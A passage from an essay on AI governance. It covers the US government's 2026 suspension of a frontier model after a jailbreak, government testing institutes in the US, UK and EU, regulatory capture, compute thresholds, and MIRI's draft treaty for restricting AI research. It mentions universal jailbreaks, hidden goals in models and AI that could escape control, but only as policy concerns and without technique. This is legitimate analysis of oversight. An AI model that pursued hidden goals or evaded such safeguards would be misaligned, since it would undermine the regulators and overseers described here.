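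It isn't publicly known whether anyone in government did so before Lutnick sent the letter. When Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, about this in July, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". Members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, and he said another part of the department, CAISSI, handled assessments. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to.

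Kessler's answer shows that the government had experts available, but not what they advised. Anthropic says that CAISSI's researchers tested both its original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISSI has not published its own account. Its testers may have warned Lutnick about the jailbreak or told him it was minor, or he may never have asked them.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Reuters later saw the letter and reported, in the Miami Herald (2026), that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Intelligence agencies may know a good deal about who might obtain a model that they can't publish,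 and this concern could justify restricting a model even if its safeguards were excellent.

Others thought that technical concerns had little to do with it. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was not seriously frightened by the model and was punishing Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of Claude. A senior official in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* instead blamed the company's response to the problem and a loss of trust, so even this account based the decision partly on Anthropic's behavior.

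Technical staff played a clearer part in ending the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Lutnick allowed some organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on future releases. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) concluded that the Commerce Department had "strong-armed" the company into changing its safety protocols.

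On 26 June, OpenAI also limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a scheme isn't really voluntary if the government punishes companies that don't cooperate. The think tank, which opposes the administration, accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model but wants courts and Congress to be able to check the decision. Kessler had described similar pressure to Congress, saying companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

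The US government can remove a leading model from the market within days, and it has staff who can test one, but there is no public record of how the test results affect the decision. The Fable case was fairly easy because it concerned safeguards against misuse on a model that already existed. If a future Secretary had to rule on Larkfield's search for hidden goals, nobody could check the ruling by running the same prompts on Claude Haiku.

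### Britain and the European Union

Britain has the strongest team of government testers but has given it little formal power. That team, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has a budget of about $80 million a year, judging by the Associated Press comparison. The institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, including some who had come from leading AI companies. It also does alignment research, such as work by Bowkis and colleagues on handing that research to AI. A British minister can therefore ask a civil servant about an alignment scheme and expect an informed answer.

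UK AISI gets access to models by agreement. It tried to break Fable's safeguards before the launch, as did the US government, private firms and Anthropic's own staff. Together they spent thousands of hours on it, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. This was an improvement, because UK AISI had reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Anthropic still expects someone to find one in Fable eventually.

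The institute still publishes technical guidance, including guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*), but it can't block a release. If its testers found that a model was dangerous, they could warn the company and ministers but would have to rely on someone else to act. The US government, whose testing centre has an eighth of the funding, switched off a model that the British institute had helped to test, and British users lost access too.

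The European Union has gone furthest in giving regulators legal access to AI models and influence over their developers. According to an essay in Just Security, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document what the models can do and to reduce systemic risks, those large enough to affect the European market or society as a whole. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, test a model through its interface or source code, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. These powers were due to start in August 2026.

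In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. Many of them don't examine advanced models, because the office also funds research and promotes the use of AI. The Act adds a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete danger across the Union, and the Commission can then investigate.

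Experts can use the alert to start an investigation even if no official has noticed a problem, but the Commission doesn't have to agree with them. The Act also requires panel members to be independent of AI developers, which reduces conflicts of interest but excludes many of the people who know the newest models best. The Commission can partly make up for this by demanding access, but a company can hand over every document the Commission asks for and still know far better what to look for.

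An official in Brussels has more legal power over a developer than UK AISI's director does, but the director can probably call on more people who have tested the newest models. Neither the EU nor the UK has yet had to stop a company from using an alignment scheme that the company believed in.

### What gets legislators' attention

Legislators choose what powers testers and regulators have, usually without much technical knowledge. DeFranco and Biersmith assert in *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) that most policymakers can't judge whether a new AI technology is safe or needs oversight, and so must depend on experts. If they are right, how well legislators choose these powers depends a good deal on whether they listen to experts.

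For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of three types of email. Some emails offered expert information with fact sheets, others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and those sent to a control group gave only background about the think tank. The researchers then counted who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

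*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that expert information in emails to legislators raised engagement by 28% compared with control emails, while stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories were just as effective as expert information. Emails about ethics also did as well as emails about economic competition. Members of well-resourced legislatures engaged much more than others, so the legislatures with the least information may be the hardest to reach.

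A click shows interest but not agreement or understanding, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. A legislator who opens a story about a wrongful arrest may also read the fact sheet. Still, the result should worry anyone who expects technical accuracy alone to get legislators' attention. A vivid story about a harmless system might interest them as much as a careful account of a dangerous one, and there is not yet a story about hidden goals in a neural network that is as clear as Williams's arrest.

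Legislators respond to information when someone brings it to them. Adam Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) describes an experiment that randomly gave state legislators policy research about pending proposals. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Zelizer found that briefings made legislators more likely to co-sponsor the bills, and that the effect spread to colleagues who shared their offices. The Niskanen piece also describes Christian Fong's finding that when legislators joined a new committee mid-term, their usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's subject.

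This suggests that a parliament could do better on AI without training every member. A few well-informed legislators on the right committee might be enough, since their colleagues would follow them, though they would do so even when those legislators were wrong.

Congress once employed its own experts to assess technology. From 1972 to 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote reports for congressional committees on subjects from nuclear war to genetic engineering. Its experts could study a question for a year or more and had no product to sell, but Congress could ignore their findings. The office closed after a new majority cut its funding.

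### Witnesses, fellows and company staff

Most legislators now rely on other people's expertise. Congress gathers expert information mainly through committee hearings, according to Dye's draft paper on how committees choose between academics, think tanks, agencies and advocacy groups. Dye argues that academics should make up a larger share of witnesses when an issue is new and a smaller share as it matures. AI has produced many new issues at once, which would favour academics, but companies hold the newest models and few academics have full access to them.

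Witnesses can tell a committee things its staff don't know, and members can question them in public. But politicians choose the witnesses, and a chairman who wants to hear that alignment is nearly solved can find a qualified person who thinks so. Hearings are also short. In five minutes, a senator can ask whether a company tested its model for hidden goals, but would struggle to find out whether the test could have detected them.

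Fellowships bring experts into government for extended periods. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, usually for a year. A fellow can read a bill while it is being drafted, and can explain technical claims and admit uncertainty to the legislator in private. The legislator gets a trained scientist at little or no cost, and some fellows stay in government afterwards.

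Outside organisations often pay for the fellows who give governments technical expertise. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was placing AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies with money from Open Philanthropy, a funder whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic. Critics said this steered legislators towards distant dangers and rules that would suit the leading companies. Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows what policies to support. Even an honest fellow can share a funder's priorities, because a funder that worries about AI takeover will tend to choose people who worry about it too. An office could reduce this problem by hiring fellows from several programmes or by paying them itself.

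The people who know a model best usually work for the company that made it. They know which training methods they tried and abandoned, which tests gave odd results, and what the model does when it is stuck. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic offered to place technical staff alongside government evaluators, give the government a significant amount of computing power, and contribute tests and tools for the industry to use. This help could allow a centre with $10 million a year to evaluate a model thoroughly rather than superficially.

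Relying on AI companies for technical help could also lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, even without bribery. Suppose Anthropic supplies the tests, the computing power and an engineer to explain the results. Honest government testers may still look only for the failures that Anthropic has thought of. If they then apply Anthropic's tests to its competitors, a company with a different approach to safety may do badly for reasons unrelated to how dangerous its models are. Testers who hope to work at an AI company one day also have a reason not to antagonize it.

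The US Federal Aviation Administration has long delegated much of the work of certifying aircraft to manufacturers' employees, because it could never employ enough engineers to check everything. Flying became extremely safe under this arrangement. But Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and the agency's own engineers did not fully understand a new flight-control system that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

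The agency had engineers who could have understood the system if they had received a full account of it. An alignment regulator's staff might not understand a scheme even with a full account, so they would find it harder to notice when a company's engineers left something out.

CAISSI's position is delicate because the government has asked it to help the industry as well as test it. NIST (2025) announced the centre's previous name and described the centre as industry's primary point of contact within the US government. Budd praised its staff as a trusted resource for leading American AI companies. Testers need this trust to get voluntary access, and they could lose it by publishing a damaging report. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may sincerely want a competent tester, but may also prefer one that depends on its cooperation. Anthropic,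 for example, would have found a competent tester useful in June.

Barring anyone with an industry background would be a poor solution. Burns had worked for two of the companies he would have tested, which is a conflict of interest, but he had also studied a central problem in alignment. A government could have let him lead the centre while someone else handled decisions about his former employers. It could also accept Anthropic's engineers and computing power but choose the tests itself and keep some of them secret from the company. A research centre with no developer funding could then repeat the most important tests.

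According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may instead let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, which writes and enforces rules for its members. Clayton knows the model well because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises that body. The commission has thousands of staff, can reject the brokers' rules, and can examine their accounts to see whether customers lost money. If AI companies wrote a standard for alignment, the government would need people who could tell whether a model that met it was safe.

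## Regulating by type of research

A government would need fewer such people if its rules did not depend on whether a model or an alignment scheme was sound. How many fewer depends on how lawmakers describe the work they restrict.

### What makes a rule a category rule

A rule based on type of research, such as a ban on fully automated AI research, applies equally to a brilliant team and an incompetent one if they do the same kind of work.

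Lawmakers could also regulate Larkfield by outcome, quantity or intention. They might punish the company if its model caused a disaster, limit how much computation it uses, or forbid it to try to build superintelligence. Under a rule about intention, a court could convict one of two companies running identical code because only that company had written down its ambitions. The FLOP limits in MIRI's draft treaty are, strictly speaking, rules about quantity. Like category rules, they don't depend on the quality of a safety case, but the same kind of work can fall above or below the limit.

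A ban defined by outcome would act too late. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, the lawyer Hernandez (2025) criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction, pointing out that if such a law takes effect only after the harm has happened, nobody will be left to enforce it. An official could try to apply the ban earlier by predicting which systems might cause extinction, but she would then have to judge whether Larkfield's scheme works.

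Other laws let regulators act on dangerous conditions before anyone is hurt. Under European data protection law, for example, they can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in. Hernandez wants similar rules against AI systems with specific dangerous abilities, which might include copying themselves, gathering resources or systematically deceiving people. A developer can usually confirm that a model has such an ability only after training it. That is early enough if staff can delete the model, but not if it can already escape.

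The 2024 essay *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* considers a ban on work intended to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means systems more capable in general than humanity. A government might make it illegal to conspire to write such a system, or to pay someone whose job description mentions building one. Courts already judge intentions when they distinguish murder from other killings. The essay argues that even a ban people could evade would slow the work, because most researchers want to publish and to have their society's approval.

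Companies would soon remove the telltale phrases from their job descriptions, though, and a team with harmless aims could still build something dangerous by accident. Hernandez adds that society can tolerate an occasional wrong verdict in a murder trial, but not an AI ban that companies mostly avoid. She compares this to how multinationals legally avoid most of their tax.

Legal scholars draw a related distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a law against driving at an excessive speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers work out a rule before anyone acts, while a court works out what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is more worthwhile if the same situation comes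 up often. Rules also fit some cases badly. The speed limit penalizes a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road, but allows someone to drive at 50 in thick fog.

A merits review falls between the two, because the official decides before the company acts but judges each case separately. On cost alone, reviews might suit the largest training runs, which are rare and differ from one another, while rules would suit researchers' thousands of small experiments. But this comparison assumes that somebody with enough money can find the right answer. If nobody can yet tell whether Larkfield's scheme will work, spending more on each review won't help much.

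### Counting computation

Some laws already apply to AI developers based on how much computation they use to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers may cross either threshold, but those who do take on extra duties, such as assessing their models' risks or publishing a safety framework. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty reports about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, the first being GPT-4.

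An inspector can estimate the computation in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at half their maximum speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The inspector needs accurate records for this calculation, but not a theory of what the network is learning.

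Computation measures the size of an effort, though, and only roughly indicates how dangerous the result will be. MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit training by what the finished system could do, but they settled on computation because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. Hernandez expects policymakers to choose computation for much the same reason, and expects company lawyers to look for ways around it.

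The measure also becomes less useful over time. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold each year. Larkfield wants to train its model with 10²⁶ FLOP. At that rate, a company could match that model with 10²⁴ FLOP about 4.2 years later, and with 10²² about 8.4 years later. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. MIRI's researchers doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway, so their treaty restricts research as well as computation.

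### The case for categories

Why might officials find it easier to judge types of research than alignment schemes? A reconstruction of the argument, pieced together from several writers, has three premises:

1. An official can see what type of work a team is doing before the work produces results.
2. She has to predict less to classify a project than to judge whether an alignment scheme will work.
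3. She can refuse a project of a banned type without refuting the applicant's theory.

If all three are true, officials who can't tell good schemes from bad ones could still enforce a ban.

The closest published argument is *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it*, an essay that favours an international treaty to dismantle the industry that makes AI chips. If the United States and China let AI development continue under supervision, they would have to agree on which computations to allow. They would need safety tests, but no existing set of tests can show that a model won't "go rogue", and each country would prefer tests that suited its own models. The essay concludes that the agreement could fail at any point that requires subjective judgement.

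This supports the second premise, but the essay's solution goes much further than a category rule. If nobody can make the chips, inspectors have few projects left to classify. Some of the difficulty also comes from rivalry between two countries, which a national regulator wouldn't face with a domestic company. One reader objected that a policy can be harder to enforce and still be better overall if its other advantages are large enough.

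The first premise is true of work that needs a lot of equipment. An inspector can see Larkfield preparing a large training run months before anyone knows how the model will behave. The premise is less useful for ideas. Suppose a mathematician develops a way to compress images, and a year later somebody finds that it halves the cost of training language models. An inspector who visited her would have correctly identified her work as image compression, but he could not have known from that where it would lead.

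The truth of the second premise depends on whether the category describes what people do or what their work will cause. An inspector can check whether a team is training a language model. If the law instead restricts research that makes AI more capable, she has to predict the results of an experiment nobody has run. This may be easier than predicting how a superhuman system will behave, since researchers can often guess whether a new training method will help, but she would still need expertise.

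The third premise addresses Soares's worry that officials will find it socially hard to keep refusing, because Larkfield's regulator could say that the law bans such training runs. The company would then have a strong reason to argue that its project belongs to another category, perhaps by calling the successor an update of its existing model. The regulator could reject that argument more confidently if the law described an activity, because she could check the company's code and records.

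### What MIRI's treaty would restrict

MIRI's draft treaty shows in detail how governments might combine these rules. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require supervision of those above 10²², and ban anyone from using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't take those models back, but they could try to stop people from greatly improving them. Under these rules, Larkfield could make modest adjustments to its current model but could not train the successor.

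Before a supervised run, the developer would have to report its training code, its data and the computation it expected to use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list kept by the treaty's technical body, which would draw its staff from member countries. The body could exempt some work, such as safety evaluations and medical technology.

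The approved list is the purest category rule in the treaty. An inspector compares a company's code with the list and refuses any technique that isn't on it, even a harmless one. She must be a good enough programmer to notice a new method disguised as an old one, but only the people who decide what to add to the list have to forecast anything. The essay on stopping AI considers a similar list of permitted computations and warns that the problem becomes much harder if officials have to keep updating the list, because they need to agree on standards.

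The draft treaty also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation was trying to create superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent, only how much computation the developer had used.

Under Article VIII of the treaty, a Research Controls division would sort all restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited (the other published version says "banned"). Governments would have to monitor controlled research and make it available for review, and prevent prohibited research. Nobody could fund, teach, publish or host prohibited work. The division could change the boundaries as the science changed, and in an emergency the technical body's head could change them immediately for 30 days. Article VIII gives no test for deciding which class research belongs in, so the division's staff would have to choose.

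### Five projects under two wordings

The two published versions of Article VIII would require very different amounts of prediction. *Article VIII* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website covers any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems) that would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop or use. It also covers better AI chips, all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and new methods for distributed training, which spreads the work across many separate computers.

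MIRI's longer paper proposes restricting "only research that would materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. It defines ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its examples of restricted research include training methods that would "significantly increase" general capabilities towards that level or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to reach it. The paper would permit research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, provided this doesn't advance general abilities.

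The following projects are invented, and lawyers could argue about some of the answers.

| Project | Website wording | Paper's wording |
|---|---|---|
| A new algorithm cuts the computation needed to train large language models by 4% | Restricted | Probably allowed, since 4% is not a dramatic reduction |
| A new method lets six hospitals train a tumour-detection model together without sharing patients' scans | Restricted | Allowed, unless the method would help someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities |
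| A researcher writes a reasoning program on a laptop, using formal logic and no machine learning | Restricted | Allowed, unless it would materially advance towards superintelligence |
| A company designs an AI chip that does the same work with a fifth less electricity | Restricted | Restricted |
| A company writes software that lets an existing model plan and check its own work for weeks, without changing its weights | Probably allowed | Restricted if it would materially advance towards superintelligence |

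The chip is the easiest case because both versions name chip design and an engineer can measure how much electricity a chip uses. The other projects are harder under the paper's wording, since an official has to estimate how much closer each would bring the world to a system that nobody has built. She might have to ask the same experts whose disagreements made alignment schemes hard to judge.

Small improvements can also add up. If researchers could combine 27 separate savings of 4%, they would cut the computation needed by about two-thirds (0.96²⁷ ≈ 0.33), roughly a typical year's progress. An official who considered each project alone might allow all 27, because none would materially advance towards superintelligence, whereas the website's wording would restrict them all.

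The transformer would have been another difficult case. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages. An official using the paper's wording might have classed their proposal as research on a specific application, which the treaty encourages. The website's wording would probably have restricted it, but also a great many ideas that came to nothing.

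The broader wording still requires prediction, because the team with the new algorithm can't know whether it will save 4% of the computation or none until they run an experiment. To stop the work in time, officials would have to restrict attempts to improve frontier methods, including failed ones. The rule would then depend on intention again, though the team's code and notes would usually show what it was trying to do.

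The logic program shows why someone might still prefer the broader wording. Banning only machine learning could encourage researchers to look for other ways of building AI, and MIRI's researchers fear that these might need far fewer chips. Under the broader wording, an inspector can restrict the program without deciding whether it is a toy or the start of something important, but she also restricts a lot of hopeless or harmless work.

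A longer list of restricted work can still have gaps, as the planning software shows. The paper's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" includes data, network designs and training algorithms, but excludes methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as writing better instructions for a model. Under that definition, the website's wording probably wouldn't cover the planning software, even if the software made the model far more capable. The paper's wording could cover it, but only after somebody had predicted the software's effect.

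### Finding research that needs few chips

Even with a clear definition, governments would need to find out who was doing the restricted work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how they could. Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of their time. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips.

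The treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors who watched only the monitored facilities could therefore have missed about half the innovations in the study. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

Large clusters would still matter, because a simple count of innovations treats them all as equally important. The benefits of some of the most valuable innovations depend on scale, and many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret team might develop a promising method on a few chips but need a large, monitored cluster to test it at scale or train a powerful model with it. Inspectors could then catch the team by checking the cluster's training code for unfamiliar methods. This check would miss a team that also had a large secret data centre, which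 Scher considers the most difficult problem.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Eight target secret projects and include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and sting operations. Twelve apply to organisations the authorities already know about, such as placing auditors in their offices or using AI to review their code. Five would monitor how people use declared chips, and three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Some mechanisms are ready to use, but others need years of research. Not all of them are verification in the usual sense.

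Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find secret projects, according to Scher. A company can hide eight chips more easily than it can stop an employee from talking. Relatively few people can advance the most capable AI, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computation to develop a frontier model. *Article IX* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website suggests monitoring where some researchers work and even where they are. It also suggests placing auditors in projects "difficult to distinguish" from restricted research, so inspectors would sometimes need close access just to classify the work.

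Criminal penalties would deter many researchers without anyone having to catch them. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold saving in computation would take about 42 years instead of 4.2. A single breakthrough could make that estimate badly wrong, and the researchers who continued might be unusually determined or talented.

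AI systems that do research could weaken these measures. They are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, and a company that relied on them would have fewer employees who might inform the authorities. However, Scher notes that closely monitoring an AI system would raise fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a scientist. Inspectors could only monitor AI systems running on chips they had found.

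Scher deliberately leaves open which research to restrict, but the choice would affect nearly every enforcement mechanism. If a treaty banned all new training, software could try to distinguish training a model from running one. Scher expects most realistic definitions of restricted research to be harder to enforce this way. He also suggests researchers could register their plans in advance, but warns that reviewers would struggle to predict what the research would lead to.

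Some people would rather restrict hardware than research. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario presenting Plan A, one reader argued that limits on data centres won't be enough if scientists can publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict what researchers publish and teach. A defender of Plan A replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety cases. A contributor to the scenario preferred severe limits on the chip supply, which might gain 15 to 30 years by slowing research indirectly.

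Officials could limit chips without classifying ideas, and chips are much easier to count. But if a small experiment revealed a way to use much less computation, officials might have to choose between restricting publication and letting everyone use it.

### What the author of a rule must know

A rule based on the type of research can be easier to enforce but harder to write. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares detailed rules for advanced AI with broad principles. A principle might require developers to make their systems safe and secure, while a rule might require them to test for dangerous abilities by a particular method. Specific rules are easier for companies to follow and cheaper for regulators to enforce. But they can quickly go out of date, or encourage companies to meet the requirements without thinking about safety.

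Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mainly with principles, have regulators and outside experts closely oversee how companies follow them, and urgently build up regulators' skills. The rules should probably become more specific as people learn more. They agree with Soares that regulators have limited expertise and that many safety practices are immature, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion, partly because they assume regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

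A serious objection to any rule that tells companies how to make AI safe is that the regulator may choose the wrong method. A regulator who requires every developer to use reinforcement learning from human feedback must know that it works better than the alternatives, including ones that nobody has invented. If she is wrong, every company will make the same mistake. A rule that sets a principle instead of prescribing a method would let a company with a better method use it.

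The objection is weaker against a ban on building something. A legislature can ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP without knowing which alignment method works, as long as it knows that larger runs are too dangerous to allow. It can also allow for its ignorance with a wide safety margin. MIRI's researchers chose their limit this way, setting it slightly below the computation used to train models that were close to the best in August 2025. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy will consider such a margin very wasteful.

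A ban on only the research that would materially advance towards superintelligence needs more knowledge than a broader ban, because the treaty's staff must identify that research and keep revising their answer. In this case, Schuett and colleagues are right that detailed rules can demand more expertise than principles do. The keepers of the approved list would need similar expertise if they wanted to admit harmless new techniques.

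It is less clear that regulators can assess companies' practices well. They can check whether a company tested its model and acted on the results. But to decide whether Larkfield's practices are adequate, they would have to judge whether its search for hidden goals would work on a stronger model. A principle that requires systems to be safe leaves that question to the regulator. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

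The two proposals also differ in timing. Under Schuett and colleagues' plan, companies would keep building advanced AI while regulators learned enough to write specific rules. MIRI would impose strict rules first and allow more development once scientists understood alignment. As with process rules, the choice between them depends on whether early mistakes would be small enough to learn from.

### Blocking useful work and lifting the ban

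In merits review, most mistaken approvals come from the large number of bad schemes. Under a category rule, if most of the projects screened are harmless, their large number leads to many mistaken rejections. Suppose inspectors examine 10,000 machine learning projects, of which 500 are of a restricted type, and classify 95% of each group correctly. They catch 475 restricted projects and miss 25, but they also wrongly stop 475 permitted ones, so half of the projects they stop are legal. Appeals could correct some of these errors if the applicants were able to wait.

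A rule can also block useful work even when inspectors apply it perfectly. The new hospital method might save lives, and cutting computation by 4% would reduce electricity use. MIRI's researchers say restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope their restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI but expect them to be somewhat broad within it. The restrictions might even block work that would help with alignment, unless lawmakers can exempt it without creating a loophole.

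Small teams would be burdened most. MIRI's summary compares 16 H100-equivalents to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Such a cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, and the laboratory would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors for a longer run. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a brief on the research by Guha and colleagues, warns that licensing could hinder useful safety research by burdening groups with few resources. A ban on the largest runs would mostly affect rich companies, but requiring permits for medium-sized runs could have the same effect as licensing.

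Governments would have to weigh these losses against the chance of preventing a disaster, and the losses would grow the longer the ban lasted. Eventually someone would have to decide whether to lift it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined eight international agreements or groups of agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None specified conditions under which the whole agreement would end because it had achieved its purpose.

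Finke wants an AI treaty to have conditions that track the real danger and that everyone can tell have been met, but these aims conflict. Everyone can tell when a fixed expiry date has passed, but AI might be no safer by then. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might disagree with its verdict or with the question they had given it. Companies would also have a strong incentive to satisfy whatever condition the treaty set, whether or not doing so made AI safer.

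Finke recommends giving a new organisation a fixed period to work out the conditions for safe development. It would have years to do this, and no company would be waiting for a licence to train its next model. Governments would then have to decide whether to trust the conditions the organisation proposed.

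## The line between alignment research and capabilities research

A ban on AI research would interfere least with useful work if it prohibited research that makes AI more powerful and allowed research that makes it safer. MIRI's draft treaty does not make that distinction, since Article VIII exempts research on specific applications but has no explicit exception for alignment research. According to the notes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a ban would have to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. Much alignment research might have one of these effects.

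An official who wanted to exempt alignment research would need a way to recognise it. She could go by the researchers' aims, the work they do, or what their results will lead to. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems well enough but cause confusion when people apply them to research.

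Alignment research can be confused with capabilities research because some work that is arguably alignment research can also make a model more capable. Examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, interpretability, using AI to do alignment research, and trying to make a model give fewer false answers.

### Judging by the researcher's aim

In the discussion of Ngo's essay, one reader preferred to define alignment research as work whose main goal is to make AI aligned, arguing that people know their own motives much better than they know the long-term effects of their work. The definition suits the reader's purpose, which was to advise researchers on what to work on. It would work less well in a law, because researchers who wanted an exemption would have a strong reason to say that alignment was their main goal, even if it wasn't.

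Even if everyone answered honestly, a lot of research would still get through. Ngo replied that a team might train a frontier model to study how to align it, and would then count as alignment researchers. Larkfield could sincerely make the same case for its successor. Researchers developed human feedback training partly to get AI to do what people want, and it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. A company that tries to reduce false answers usually wants both a safer model and a better product. Some interpretability researchers are mainly curious about how networks work, so under the reader's definition their work is neither alignment nor capabilities research.

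Classifying research by its aim is even less useful when AI does the research. Larkfield could have copies of its model work on alignment on Monday and on cheaper training on Tuesday, so an inspector who visited on Monday would see only alignment research.

People already use the safety label loosely. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes how work by safety teams or famous safety researchers often counts as safety research by default. Companies improve their image by presenting capability work as safety work, and researchers can get grants that way. A legal exemption for safety research would give both a much stronger reason to do it.

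*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* points out that courts can judge intentions. To enforce a ban on building AGI, a prosecutor would only have to show that a company had a forbidden aim. But an official who granted exemptions would have to be satisfied that applicants had a good aim, and that their work would not make AI much more capable anyway.

### Judging by the effect

Lawmakers care most about what research leads to, so they might try to write rules based on its effects. Ngo gives three reasons why this is difficult.

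Good research often turns out to matter in fields its authors weren't studying. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars arrived at laws that also govern objects on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led him to principles that apply to all life. Ngo expects any big advance in understanding neural networks to have many uses too. He lists five cases in which alignment work has made AI more capable or plausibly will:

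- Human feedback makes language models more obedient, but also better at carrying out tasks coherently.
- AI critics that help people supervise other models can also improve training data. In one study they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.
- Interpretability researchers can change a network's internal signals while it runs, which may draw more capable behaviour out of it.
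- Methods for getting a model to reveal what it knows could help it use that knowledge, for example about how proteins fold.
- MIRI kept some of its own mathematical research on how agents reason secret, because it thought the work might advance capabilities.

MIRI, which now wants governments to classify AI research, was unsure whether its own work was alignment or capabilities research.

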